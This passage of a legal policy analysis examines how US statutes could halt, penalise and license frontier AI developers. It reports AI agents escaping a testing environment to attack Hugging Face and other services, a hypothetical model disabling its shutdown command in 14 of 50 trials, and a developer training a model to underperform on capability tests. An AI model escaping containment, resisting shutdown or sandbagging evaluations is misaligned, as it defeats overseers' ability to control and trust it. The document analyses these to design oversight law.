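A warrant for a safety inspection is easier to get than one for a criminal search, because the agency can show either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. A search for evidence of a crime needs a criminal warrant, based on probable cause. Judges can issue warrants within hours, so the statute should provide for a judge to be on call for the agency.

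Officials can enter without a warrant if waiting would be too dangerous. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters could enter a burning building and stay for a reasonable time to look for the cause, but investigators who returned weeks later needed a warrant. Officials could probably enter an AI data center on the same basis to stop an attack in progress, but they would need a warrant to return the next month for the company's records.

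Inspectors may search businesses without a warrant in some industries with a history of close regulation, such as mining and gun dealing. Congress should not assume that AI will qualify. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries and refused to add hotels.

The Constitution sets no fixed deadline for a hearing after the government has stopped a business or taken its property. Courts weigh the owner's loss, the risk of a mistake and the public's need for quick action. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing, but found this suspension unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it upheld a law that could make a suspended bank official wait 90 days for a decision.

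The FRONTIER Act's maximum of 40 days would probably survive such a challenge, but the wait would cost a small company with 10,000 idle chips nearly $29 million. An AI statute could borrow the mining law's five-day deadline for a first, informal review, and require a full hearing within a month. Sealing a building may call for a faster review than taking equipment. In a 1993 drug case, the Court held that the government generally has to hold a hearing before it seizes real estate, because an owner cannot hide a building. There is an exception for emergencies, but officials would have to show that the data center posed a real emergency.

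### The Hugging Face attack

None of the four proposals was law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services.

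From July 11 to 13, no official knew about the attack, so nobody could have ordered a halt. Only controls already in place at OpenAI could have helped. For example, a license might have required equipment outside the agents' control to cut the connection as soon as an agent contacted an unapproved address.

On July 16, officials could have learned that Hugging Face had a serious intrusion, but not who was responsible. A Kill Switch order goes to "the covered entity at issue," and a FRONTIER order has to identify the developer and the model. The Sanders–Casar department would also have needed to know which system to disconnect. If Chilson describes it correctly, the 2024 model act might have allowed a halt across the industry. But stopping every leading developer would have been hard to justify when human criminals might have carried out the attack.

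A power to demand information would have been more useful to officials. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary issue subpoenas, but these can take weeks. A licensing agency could have required every licensed developer to check its network records within 24 hours for connections to Hugging Face. That might have identified OpenAI on July 17, three days before the company worked it out.

From July 20, officials could have named the developer if OpenAI had told them. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, so a report might not have arrived until August 4. A licensing law should require a first notice within hours, even if the developer is not yet sure what happened.

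The testing exclusion would have caused more trouble. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) presents the bill as a response to a case in which two models escaped a testing environment. Yet OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode happened during structured testing and so was not a covered incident. The government could have replied that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment," but the bill does not define "other structured testing." The text was drafted on July 13, a week before OpenAI identified its agents, so the drafters could not have had this case in mind. They should now specify that the exclusion ends when a system reaches a computer outside the test.

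The FRONTIER Act would have avoided this argument because it covers internal use. But the attack was over and had not caused a billion dollars in damage, so the Secretary would have had to find that OpenAI's continued use of the same models posed a foreseeable and material risk of much greater harm. An attack by more than 1,000 agents on several companies would probably have justified a provisional order, which could have lasted until September 3. A final order would have been harder to support if OpenAI had repaired its controls by then.

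The Sanders–Casar power fits these facts best because the department could have made OpenAI disconnect the models while officials investigated. Under the 2024 model act, a halt ordered on July 20 would have lapsed around September 20 unless the president approved it. OpenAI was already containing its agents by July 20, so an order under any of these proposals would mainly have let officials check that the containment had worked and prevented the company from restarting too soon.

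### Preventing abuse

An official with this power could use it to punish a company that had criticized the president, or to hold back one developer while a rival caught up. Idling 100,000 chips for 45 days would cost about $324 million, so the threat of an order alone might persuade a company to do what the official wanted. Officials who knew about an order in advance could also profit by trading shares, and the statute should forbid such trading.

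Presidential approval is a weak safeguard, because the president may be the one who wants the order. It protects companies only from an agency head who acts without White House support. If a commission runs the licensing system, its chair could issue an order lasting seven days, and a majority of the members could extend it to 45 days. The president could still fire members who refused, but would have to do it openly.

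The FRONTIER Act has most of the other safeguards a statute needs. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of each order within three days and must publish final orders with limited redactions. Each order must state the conditions for ending it. A developer that thinks it has met them can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Kill Switch Act also requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

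The FRONTIER Act's hearing is less convincing because the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified, or picks the officer who conducts the hearing. An administrative judge from outside the department would be more credible, and the developer could still go to court afterwards. The bill also does not compensate a company that did nothing wrong. The Center for AI Policy added compensation to its 2025 model bill, and the Atomic Energy Act provides it in some cases. The money should come from the Treasury's general funds, because an agency that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate in a real emergency.

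The bill is also meant to keep officials from bypassing these safeguards. No one in the government, including the president, could restrict a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. If this clause had been law in June, Anthropic could have asked a court to strike down the export controls on its models, provided the controls were based substantially on such a risk.

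If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and a licensing law, a developer might use this clause to argue that the licensing agency could not suspend the developer's license in an emergency, because only the Secretary of Commerce could act on that ground. The FRONTIER Act exempts laws that expressly refer to its emergency section, so the licensing law would need to include that reference.

An official might ignore a real emergency, which safeguards against hasty orders would not prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider issuing an order. Congress could require the Secretary to issue a written decision within two days of the report and send a copy to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. It should also shorten the assessor's deadline, because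 a large training run could finish within those 72 hours.

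## What should the crimes be, and when should executives be liable?

A large company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and its shareholders would bear that cost rather than the executive who decided to ignore a stop order. A prison sentence would punish the executive directly. If Congress wants to use the threat of prison, the statute has to specify the crimes, the mental state (mens rea) each requires, and when an executive is guilty of something a subordinate did.

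### Five crimes

Existing federal law has a fairly close equivalent for each act that a superintelligence ban might punish:

| Act | State of mind the statute should require | Closest existing crime | Usual maximum sentence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without a license | Knowledge of the run's size and of the missing license | Running a reactor without a license | 10 years |
| Building a banned system | Knowledge or recklessness | Making an atomic weapon | Life |
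| Lying to the regulator | Knowledge that the statement is false | Making a false statement to a federal agency | Five years |
| Defying a stop order | Knowledge of the order | Obstructing officials who come to take back nuclear material | 10 years |
| Attempt or conspiracy | Intent to commit one of the other crimes | Attempting or conspiring to make an atomic weapon | Life |

Convicting someone of training without a license should require proof that they knew the run was large enough to need one, because an honest developer can miscount. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a company plans a run of 9.8 × 10²⁴. If a hardware failure forces it to repeat some of the training and it finishes at 1.01 × 10²⁵, it has broken the law, but nobody should go to prison. A civil penalty that needs no proof of fault would be enough. Requiring knowledge would make serious cases only slightly harder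 to prosecute, since a company can hardly book 10,000 chips for a month without knowing roughly how large the run will be.

The crime of building a banned system should cover recklessness as well as knowledge. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that the next stage of training will produce superintelligence and goes ahead anyway, it is reckless, even though it doesn't know that it is building a banned system. Most developers who broke the ban would probably be in this position, because few would admit even to themselves that they were building a banned system.

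A recklessness standard could cover every developer near the frontier, because each takes some risk of crossing a line that nobody can locate precisely. The statute could therefore give a defense to a developer that followed its license, reported its test results honestly and stopped when the license required. This crime should always require fault. Otherwise, a researcher whose small model unexpectedly crossed the line could spend years in prison.

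Making a false statement to the regulator should be a crime only if the person knew it was false. Forecasts of what a model will be able to do are often wrong, and developers would stop giving candid ones if an error could lead to prosecution. But concealment deserves a heavy sentence. Volkswagen installed software that recognized emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. In 2017, a federal judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped mislead American regulators, to seven years in prison for conspiracy and a Clean Air Act violation. An AI developer would be doing much the same thing if it trained a model to do badly on capability tests and then submitted the scores.

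A person who defies a stop order should be guilty if they knew about the order, even if they sincerely thought it was a mistake. Otherwise any defendant could claim that they disagreed with the agency's evidence. Defying a stop order would often be the easiest of the five crimes to prove, since prosecutors would need only the order, proof that the company received it, and the data center's power records.

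Congress would have to make attempt a crime in the statute itself, because federal law has a general conspiracy offense but no general attempt offense. An attempt offense matters more here than for most crimes because waiting until the crime is complete could be disastrous. But attempt requires intent, so the offense would not cover a developer that approached the banned level without intending to reach it. Prosecutors would have to rely on the licensing and stop-order crimes in that case.

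### The Sanders–Casar penalties

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a maximum prison sentence of 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this penalty applies to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law. The Standard reports that the penalty applies to only some of the bill's provisions, and that other people could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry.

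Including unaffiliated individuals is sensible, because someone working alone with stolen weights has no company to punish. Decision-makers are harder to define. It would be better to include anyone who approved the activity or had the authority to stop it than to rely on job titles, which would include a finance chief who knew nothing about the run and might miss a research manager who controlled it. The license application could also name one executive as responsible for each run, so that nobody could later claim the decision was someone else's.

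According to the sponsors' release, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, the bill would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. "Circumvent" is a risky word in a criminal law because a company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid the pause could be circumventing the law or obeying it. The statute should name the evasions it bans, such as splitting a training run to hide its total size.

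The release also groups the pause with the permanent ban. If the 20-year maximum covers both, an engineer who recklessly fine-tuned a covered model for a hospital could face the same maximum sentence as someone who built superintelligence. A judge would presumably give the engineer much less, but prosecutors can use a high maximum to pressure defendants to plead guilty. A separate crime for breaking the pause, with a maximum of perhaps five years, would be fairer.

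A 10-year industry ban can be a serious punishment even without prison. In 2007, three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors over the company's misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin, although prosecutors did not have to prove that the executives knew about it. They avoided prison, but the government excluded them from federal health programs for 12 years, which made them nearly unemployable in the drug industry. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the government had the power to exclude them but had not adequately explained why it chose 12 years. An AI statute should therefore explain why its ban lasts 10 years. It should also limit the ban to people who were personally at fault.

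### Is 20 years similar to the penalty for nuclear weapons?

Sanders and Casar say their maximum sentence for building superintelligence is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but it is shorter than the minimum under the main statute, 42 U.S.C. § 2272. Under that statute, anyone who breaks the Atomic Energy Act's ban on private nuclear weapons faces 25 years to life in prison.

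The comparison fits 18 U.S.C. § 832 better. That law sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for willfully taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program or knowingly giving it material support. But the same law allows a life sentence for unlawfully developing a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

The bill would imprison people for recklessness, a lower standard than in the nuclear weapons ban, which applies to people who act "knowingly." That difference is defensible because a person assembling a bomb knows what it is, while an AI developer may not know what a training run will produce. But it is also a reason to punish recklessness less severely than deliberately building a banned system, and the sponsors propose a single figure for both. A maximum of 10 years for recklessness and life for knowing violations would follow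 the nuclear laws more closely.

The biological weapons laws are a better model for grading the crimes. A person who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can get life in prison. The maximum is 10 years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, and five years for knowingly possessing a listed dangerous agent without the required registration. Making or possessing the smallpox virus without federal authority brings at least 25 years, whatever the person meant to do with it. A ban on superintelligence resembles the smallpox rule, and a license requirement for training resembles the registration rule.

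The chemical weapons law shows what can happen when a definition is too broad. It covers almost any toxic chemical not held for a peaceful purpose. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. In 2014, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to reach such a local crime. Courts might read a vague AI ban just as narrowly, which could let a dangerous developer escape conviction.

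### Two other sets of crimes

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which Senator Hawley introduced as S. 321, would create several crimes with very uneven penalties. It would bar Americans from intentionally conducting AI research in China, or working on it with a Chinese university, company or government body. An individual who did so could be fined up to $1 million and would lose any federal license, contract or grant, but the bill sets no prison term for this crime.

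The bill treats trade much more severely. Anyone who willfully imported Chinese AI technology, or exported American AI technology to China, would face the criminal penalties in the main export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison. If a court treated a download as an import, a person could get a longer sentence for downloading a Chinese model than for running a laboratory in Beijing. Hawley may have meant the trade rules mainly to stop large shipments, but he didn't limit the penalty to them.

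The research crime in S. 321 would carry no possible prison term, which would make it an infraction, the lowest grade of federal crime. But the bill would also add it to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, so the government could deport a permanent resident for it.

Requiring intent does little to narrow S. 321, because its definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions." An American professor who wrote a spreadsheet program with a colleague at a Chinese university would have the required intent. A superintelligence ban needs a precise definition as well as a demanding mens rea. S. 321's research crime also applies to Americans who work abroad, and that rule is worth copying because an American developer might otherwise move a forbidden project to another country and keep directing it.

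The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act makes it a felony to train a model after the agency has refused a permit. A developer that has received a refusal cannot plausibly claim it did not know it lacked permission. The act also makes it a crime to move a covered chip without filing a form. This should be a civil violation unless the person was trying to hide the chips, since otherwise a warehouse manager could get a criminal record over missing paperwork.

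### When is an executive guilty of someone else's violation?

Normally, a person can be convicted of a crime only if they committed it, helped with it, or agreed with others to commit it. The responsible corporate officer doctrine also allows a court to convict an executive who had the power to prevent certain violations, even without proof that the executive took part in them or knew about them.

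The doctrine comes from food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a New York company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were adulterated or mislabeled. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority thought it fairer to put the risk on people who could find out about a hazard than on a public that could do nothing about it.

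*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same idea to the president of a much larger company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors told him they had found rodents in the chain's warehouses, and a later inspection found them still in one warehouse. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted, but he was fined $250. The Court held that prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so.

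An executive has a defense if it was impossible for them to prevent the violation. Once the executive produces some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they could have prevented it. The defense is narrow because the Court expected executives to show the "highest standard of foresight and vigilance," so being busy or trusting the wrong person would not normally be enough.

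Dotterweich and Park were guilty of misdemeanors, and later cases suggest that courts would not accept a long prison sentence on the same basis. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), prosecutors charged a man with possessing an unregistered machine gun, a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew his rifle could fire automatically, partly because the penalty was so severe. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), it held that prosecutors must prove that a doctor accused of unlawful prescribing knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorized. Unlicensed training would be a similar crime, because training is legal with a license. Unless Congress clearly provided otherwise, a court would probably require proof that the developer knew it had no license.

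The most useful recent case on executive liability is *United States v. DeCoster*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016. Jack and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs made thousands of people sick with salmonella in 2010. They pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and each received three months in prison. The court upheld the sentences 2–1 but stressed that they were short and that the DeCosters had failed to act on serious problems at their farms. One judge in the majority wrote separately that prosecutors needed to show negligence. The decision does not support sending an executive to prison for 20 years for a subordinate's violation.

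Congress could create two levels of liability. An executive who was personally reckless would commit a felony. One who had the power to prevent the violation and failed to use it would commit a misdemeanor, punishable by up to one year in prison and subject to the impossibility defense. If the law punished only recklessness, executives would have some reason to discourage written warnings, because receiving one could make an otherwise innocent executive guilty. They would have much less reason to do so with the misdemeanor in place, because they could be guilty even without a warning.

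### A safety warning that nobody acts on

Suppose a company has a license for a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and its chief executive approves the run. At the third pause for testing, the safety team reports that the model disabled its shutdown command in 14 of 50 trials, an ability the statute bans. The deputy in charge of research thinks the tests are flawed and lets training continue for nine days, until inspectors arrive.

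The deputy was probably reckless. He had a specific warning, he could have stopped the run, and a pause would only have delayed the company and cost it money. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that he knowingly built a banned system, because he believed the tests were wrong. His defense would be stronger if a second team had repeated the trials and found nothing, though he should still have paused the run while they worked.

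Approving the run was lawful, so the chief executive's guilt depends on what she did afterward. If she read the safety team's report and left the decision to the deputy, she was probably reckless too. If she had told her staff to keep such reports away from her, a court could treat her as having known. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court explained that the law traditionally treats someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as just as culpable as someone who knows it.

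The case is hardest if she never saw the report and had done nothing to avoid seeing it. She would not be guilty of the felony, but under a misdemeanor based on *Park*, prosecutors could argue that she had the authority to stop the run and should have had a system that brought such warnings to her. She would have a good impossibility defense if the deputy had hidden the report and falsified the test records. The defense would probably fail if he had been free to overrule the safety team without telling her.

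The safety team should not be liable for staying at work after giving the warning. Engineers who kept the run going on the deputy's instructions are harder to judge. They should not be guilty of the felony unless they knew about the test results, but a broad ban on working in the industry might still cover them. If the ban also covered the safety team, it would remove the people most likely to notice the next violation.

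Requiring the chief executive's signature as a condition of the license would remove much of the uncertainty about what she knew. Since 2002, chief executives of public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so willfully carries up to 20. An AI license could similarly forbid a company to resume training after a test stop until its chief executive had signed a statement that she had read the results and that the model had passed.

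### Punishing harm instead

In October 2026, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would punish people for what their AI systems do. According to MeriTalk, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time."

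One advantage of this approach is that prosecutors could point to a broken computer system and a victim, and no jury would have to decide whether a model exceeded human abilities in most domains. Another is that the law would cover a small model that caused serious damage. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it knew about the risk. The main question at trial would be whether its safeguards were reasonable.

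The bill should apply "recklessly" to the person who ran the agent. If the word describes the agent, a jury would have to decide what a computer program consciously disregarded, which makes little sense. The bill's "had reason to know" standard is close to ordinary carelessness, which is a weak basis for a long sentence. The hacking law already allows up to five years for a first offense of recklessly causing serious damage, so a careless developer should face less than that.

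The larger problem for a superintelligence ban is that the bill would apply too late. It covers attempts and conspiracies to hack, but it would not apply to a company that had built a superintelligent system and not yet lost control of it. The bill could work well alongside a licensing law, as the rule for damage caused by ordinary agents, but the ban would still need a separate crime that applies during training.

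### Will long sentences discourage reporting?

A regulator depends on developers to report problems, and long prison sentences give them a reason not to. Suppose an executive discovers that a training run has crossed the legal limit and thinks she has a 10 percent chance of being caught if she says nothing. With a 20-year sentence, her expected punishment is two years if she stays silent, but she might get the full 20 if she confesses. Doubling the sentence raises those figures to four and 40 years, which gives her even more reason to stay silent.

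Long sentences may also deter less than legislators hope. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and executives may weigh risks more carefully than burglars do. Still, unannounced inspections and reliable records of chip use would probably deter more violations than raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to 30.

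A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. Aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who sends NASA a report of an accidental violation within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. In antitrust law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape prosecution, along with employees who cooperate. After the Justice Department made this protection more predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

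An AI statute could protect a company and its staff from prosecution for recklessness, and for the no-fault misdemeanor, if they:

- stopped the run as soon as they discovered the problem;
- told the agency within 24 hours;
- kept all the records and secured every copy of the weights; and
- came forward before the agency had begun to investigate.

The protection should not cover lying, defying a stop order, or knowingly building a banned system. Otherwise, a company could deliberately train a superintelligent model and confess the day it finished. A judge could still give a shorter sentence to someone who confessed to one of these crimes, because learning about a superintelligent system early would greatly benefit the public. The agency should keep its full power to halt the run and take custody of the weights, whatever protection the people involved receive.

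Employees who report violations need their own immunity, because their company may decide not to report. In the earlier example, an engineer who told the agency about the deputy's decision should keep her immunity even if the company lost its own. The Constitution protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. If the statute requires a named executive to report violations, it should bar prosecutors from using the report, or evidence they find because of it, against that executive, except in a prosecution for lying in the report. Without that rule, an executive could lawfully refuse to make a report that would be incriminating.

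## How should fines, license loss and forfeiture work?

A licensing law needs penalties for companies as well as prison terms for individuals. The government can fine a company, revoke its license, or take property connected with a violation, which is called forfeiture. A fine has to be large enough to make breaking the law unprofitable. License loss and forfeiture can stop a company from repeating the violation, but they can also hurt innocent customers and creditors.

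### How large must a fine be?

A company that cares only about money will break the law if the expected gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose an unlicensed training run would earn a company an extra $1 billion by getting a product to market early, and the company thinks it has a 25 percent chance of getting caught. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.25, or $4 billion.

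The table shows how much two companies would pay under different fines for the run in the earlier examples. That run uses 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, takes 69 days on 10,000 chips and costs about $50 million.

| Fine | Company with $40 billion in annual revenue | Expected cost to that company at 25 percent | Startup with $20 million in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day during the run | $69 million | $17 million | $69 million |
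| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | $91 million | $365 million |
| 3 percent of annual revenue | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $600,000 |
| Ten times the cost of the run | $500 million | $125 million | $500 million |

None of these fines would deter the larger company. The daily figure is the minimum in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Over a year it comes to about 0.9 percent of $40 billion, roughly the annual revenue rate that press reports gave for OpenAI in August 2026. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a higher fine, but the company could not be sure of that when deciding whether to break the law.

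The total from a daily fine also falls as the company's cluster grows, because the run takes fewer days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take a week and cost $7 million in fines. Congress could fix this by counting every day that the company keeps or uses the unlicensed model. Daily fines work better when a company keeps refusing to do something, such as hand over records, because it can stop the fines by complying.

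The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. A fine based on revenue grows with the company, but it bears little relation to the violation. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $350 billion in revenue in 2024, mostly from advertising, so it could owe $10.5 billion for a training run that would cost the company in the table $1.2 billion. The law should still count the revenue of the whole corporate group, because otherwise Alphabet could reduce its fine by training models through a subsidiary with no sales.

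A fine based on the cost of the training run is fairer to companies with large unrelated businesses than one based on revenue, and a startup can't escape it by having no revenue. But a cheap run can produce a very valuable model. The statute could set the maximum fine at the highest of a share of revenue, a multiple of the run's cost, or a multiple of the company's gain. Federal criminal law allows fines of twice the gain, but such a fine deters only if the chance of getting caught is above 50 percent.

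Better detection would make all these fines more effective. If inspections and chip records raised the chance of getting caught to 75 percent, the fine needed in the example would drop from $4 billion to about $1.3 billion, slightly more than 3 percent of the larger company's revenue.

Fines have two limits that better detection can't fix. A startup with $300 million cannot pay a larger fine, whatever the statute provides. And a company that believed it was close to controlling a superintelligent system might expect to gain more than any fine could cost it. Fines are therefore more useful for enforcing license conditions than the ban.

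The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government take all of the $357,144 that a traveler had failed to report when leaving the country, because the amount was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offense. The Court has not decided whether this protection covers companies, but the statute should reserve its largest fines for violations more serious than late filings.

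### Can the agency impose the fine itself?

Senate bill S. 2938 provides that a violator "shall be fined," without specifying who imposes the fine or whether it is civil or criminal. The distinction between civil and criminal matters for a fine that grows each day. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), a company faced a criminal fine of up to $50,000 for each day it had stored mercury without a permit. The Supreme Court held that a jury, not the judge, had to find the number of days.

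A civil fine is easier to impose, but it may still require a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own administrative judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held six to three that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury, because the claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish.

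In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed an agency to impose fines for breaking new workplace safety rules. An AI regulator could argue that training without a license is a similar offense, since nobody could have sued over it before Congress required a license. But the Court also read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly, so an agency that relied on it might lose years of penalties in one decision.

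On June 4, 2026, the Court approved a safer method, the forfeiture process used by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC had ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay more than $100 million after third parties were able to get customers' location data. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026), the companies challenged the orders in appeals courts instead of waiting for the Justice Department to sue for the money. One appeals court threw out AT&T's penalty under *Jarkesy*, while another upheld Verizon's.

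The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's process for imposing fines in an 8–1 decision by Chief Justice Roberts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026). The FCC calls these fines forfeitures, although they do not take particular property. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices treated the orders as statements of the FCC's views, which do not conclusively settle the dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that an agency can therefore find a company liable and set a penalty without a jury, as long as the company doesn't have to pay until a jury has heard the case afresh.

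An AI regulator could therefore investigate, publish its findings and propose a fine. If the company refused to pay, the government would have to sue and persuade a jury that the company was liable. The judge could probably decide the amount, because the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that the right to a jury covers liability for a civil penalty but not its size.

The regulator should state plainly in its orders that the company does not have to pay before a trial. Justice Thomas dissented in the FCC case partly because the FCC had told the companies in its orders that payment "shall be" made, and they had believed it. The majority did not decide whether that entitled them to a refund.

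Congress should also let the AI agency bring these suits itself if the Justice Department declines, and should add interest to the fines so that companies don't profit from delay. A trial could still take years, during which the company would keep both the money and the model, so the agency needs penalties that take effect sooner.

### Losing the license

An agency can generally suspend or revoke a license without a jury, because *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties. Suspension can also cost a company far more than a fine. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose about $3.3 billion if it had to close for a month, which is about nine times what it would pay in a year of fines at $1 million a day.

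Closing the whole company would often punish customers who did nothing wrong, such as hospitals that use its older, lawful models. If a developer hid the size of a training run, the agency could instead bar it from starting new runs for a year while its existing products stayed on sale. The developer would fall behind its competitors, which may worry it more than a fine, and the public would be safer during that year. The agency should suspend the license for existing products only when those products are dangerous or the developer's test results are no longer credible.

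### What is the "corporate death penalty"?

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies that violate or try to circumvent its prohibitions would face the "corporate death penalty." The phrase has no fixed legal meaning. After the September 3 announcement, Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office had not explained how the penalty would work or whether the government would liquidate a company's assets. MeriTalk took the phrase to mean forcing a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business.

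The introduced bill seems to penalize companies mainly by taking away their license and property. Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets associated with violations, and does not mention dissolution. The word "charter" may cause some of the confusion about dissolution, because the bill uses it for its federal license, but it usually means the document that creates a corporation under state law. Canceling the federal charter would end a company's advanced AI business without dissolving the company.

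Companies would get federal charters only after the pause ended, so a company that broke the pause would have no charter to lose. The bill should bar such a company from getting a charter later, at least for a number of years.

### Can federal law dissolve a state corporation?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's attorney general can ask a state court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers, but Congress cannot order state officials to do so. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not make state officers carry out a federal program.

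Congress can instead give federal courts the power to dissolve a company. The federal racketeering law already lets a judge order the "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise" if the order protects the rights of innocent people. An AI statute could use nearly the same words. The judge would order the company to close its business, pay its debts and file the dissolution papers in Delaware.

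Banking law offers another way around the problem. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, its federal regulator must hold a hearing on whether to cancel its charter. The federal government cannot cancel a state bank's charter, because it did not issue it, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can end the bank's deposit insurance, which would usually put the bank out of business. Revoking an AI developer's federal license would have much the same effect.

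Dissolving the company would add less to these penalties than it might seem, because its engineers would still know how to train the model and could join a new company the next week. The statute would also have to restrict who can buy the company's chips and research, and require approval before the people who directed the violation could run another licensed developer.

### Customers and creditors

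A Delaware company normally continues for three years after it dissolves so that it can settle lawsuits, sell its property and pay its creditors. Shareholders get whatever is left. A court could appoint a receiver to keep lawful models running during that time and sell them to a licensed company. The obvious buyers would be the remaining large developers, so keeping the models available to customers might reduce competition further.

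The losses could spread well beyond the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing power over eight years. Its suppliers have relied on those contracts to borrow and build. A president might decide not to enforce the law if doing so would cause many bankruptcies, and companies might count on this.

Courts can also get a corporate conviction wrong. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave up its right to audit public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and most of its 28,000 American employees soon had to find other work. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A court should therefore dissolve an AI company only if its senior leaders knowingly built a banned system or repeatedly defied court orders, and only after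 the company has lost its appeal.

The sponsors' wording is much broader. In their release, as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the corporate death penalty applies to violations of the pause as well as the ban, so a company could face it for fine-tuning a covered model to remove a dangerous flaw.

### Forfeiture

Forfeiture is more precise because it takes only property connected to the violation, and it can be permanent, unlike the temporary seizure of hardware in an emergency. In a civil forfeiture case, the government generally has to show that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. If it claims that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must also show a substantial connection between the property and the crime. That would cover the chips that performed an unlicensed run but not the company's sales office.

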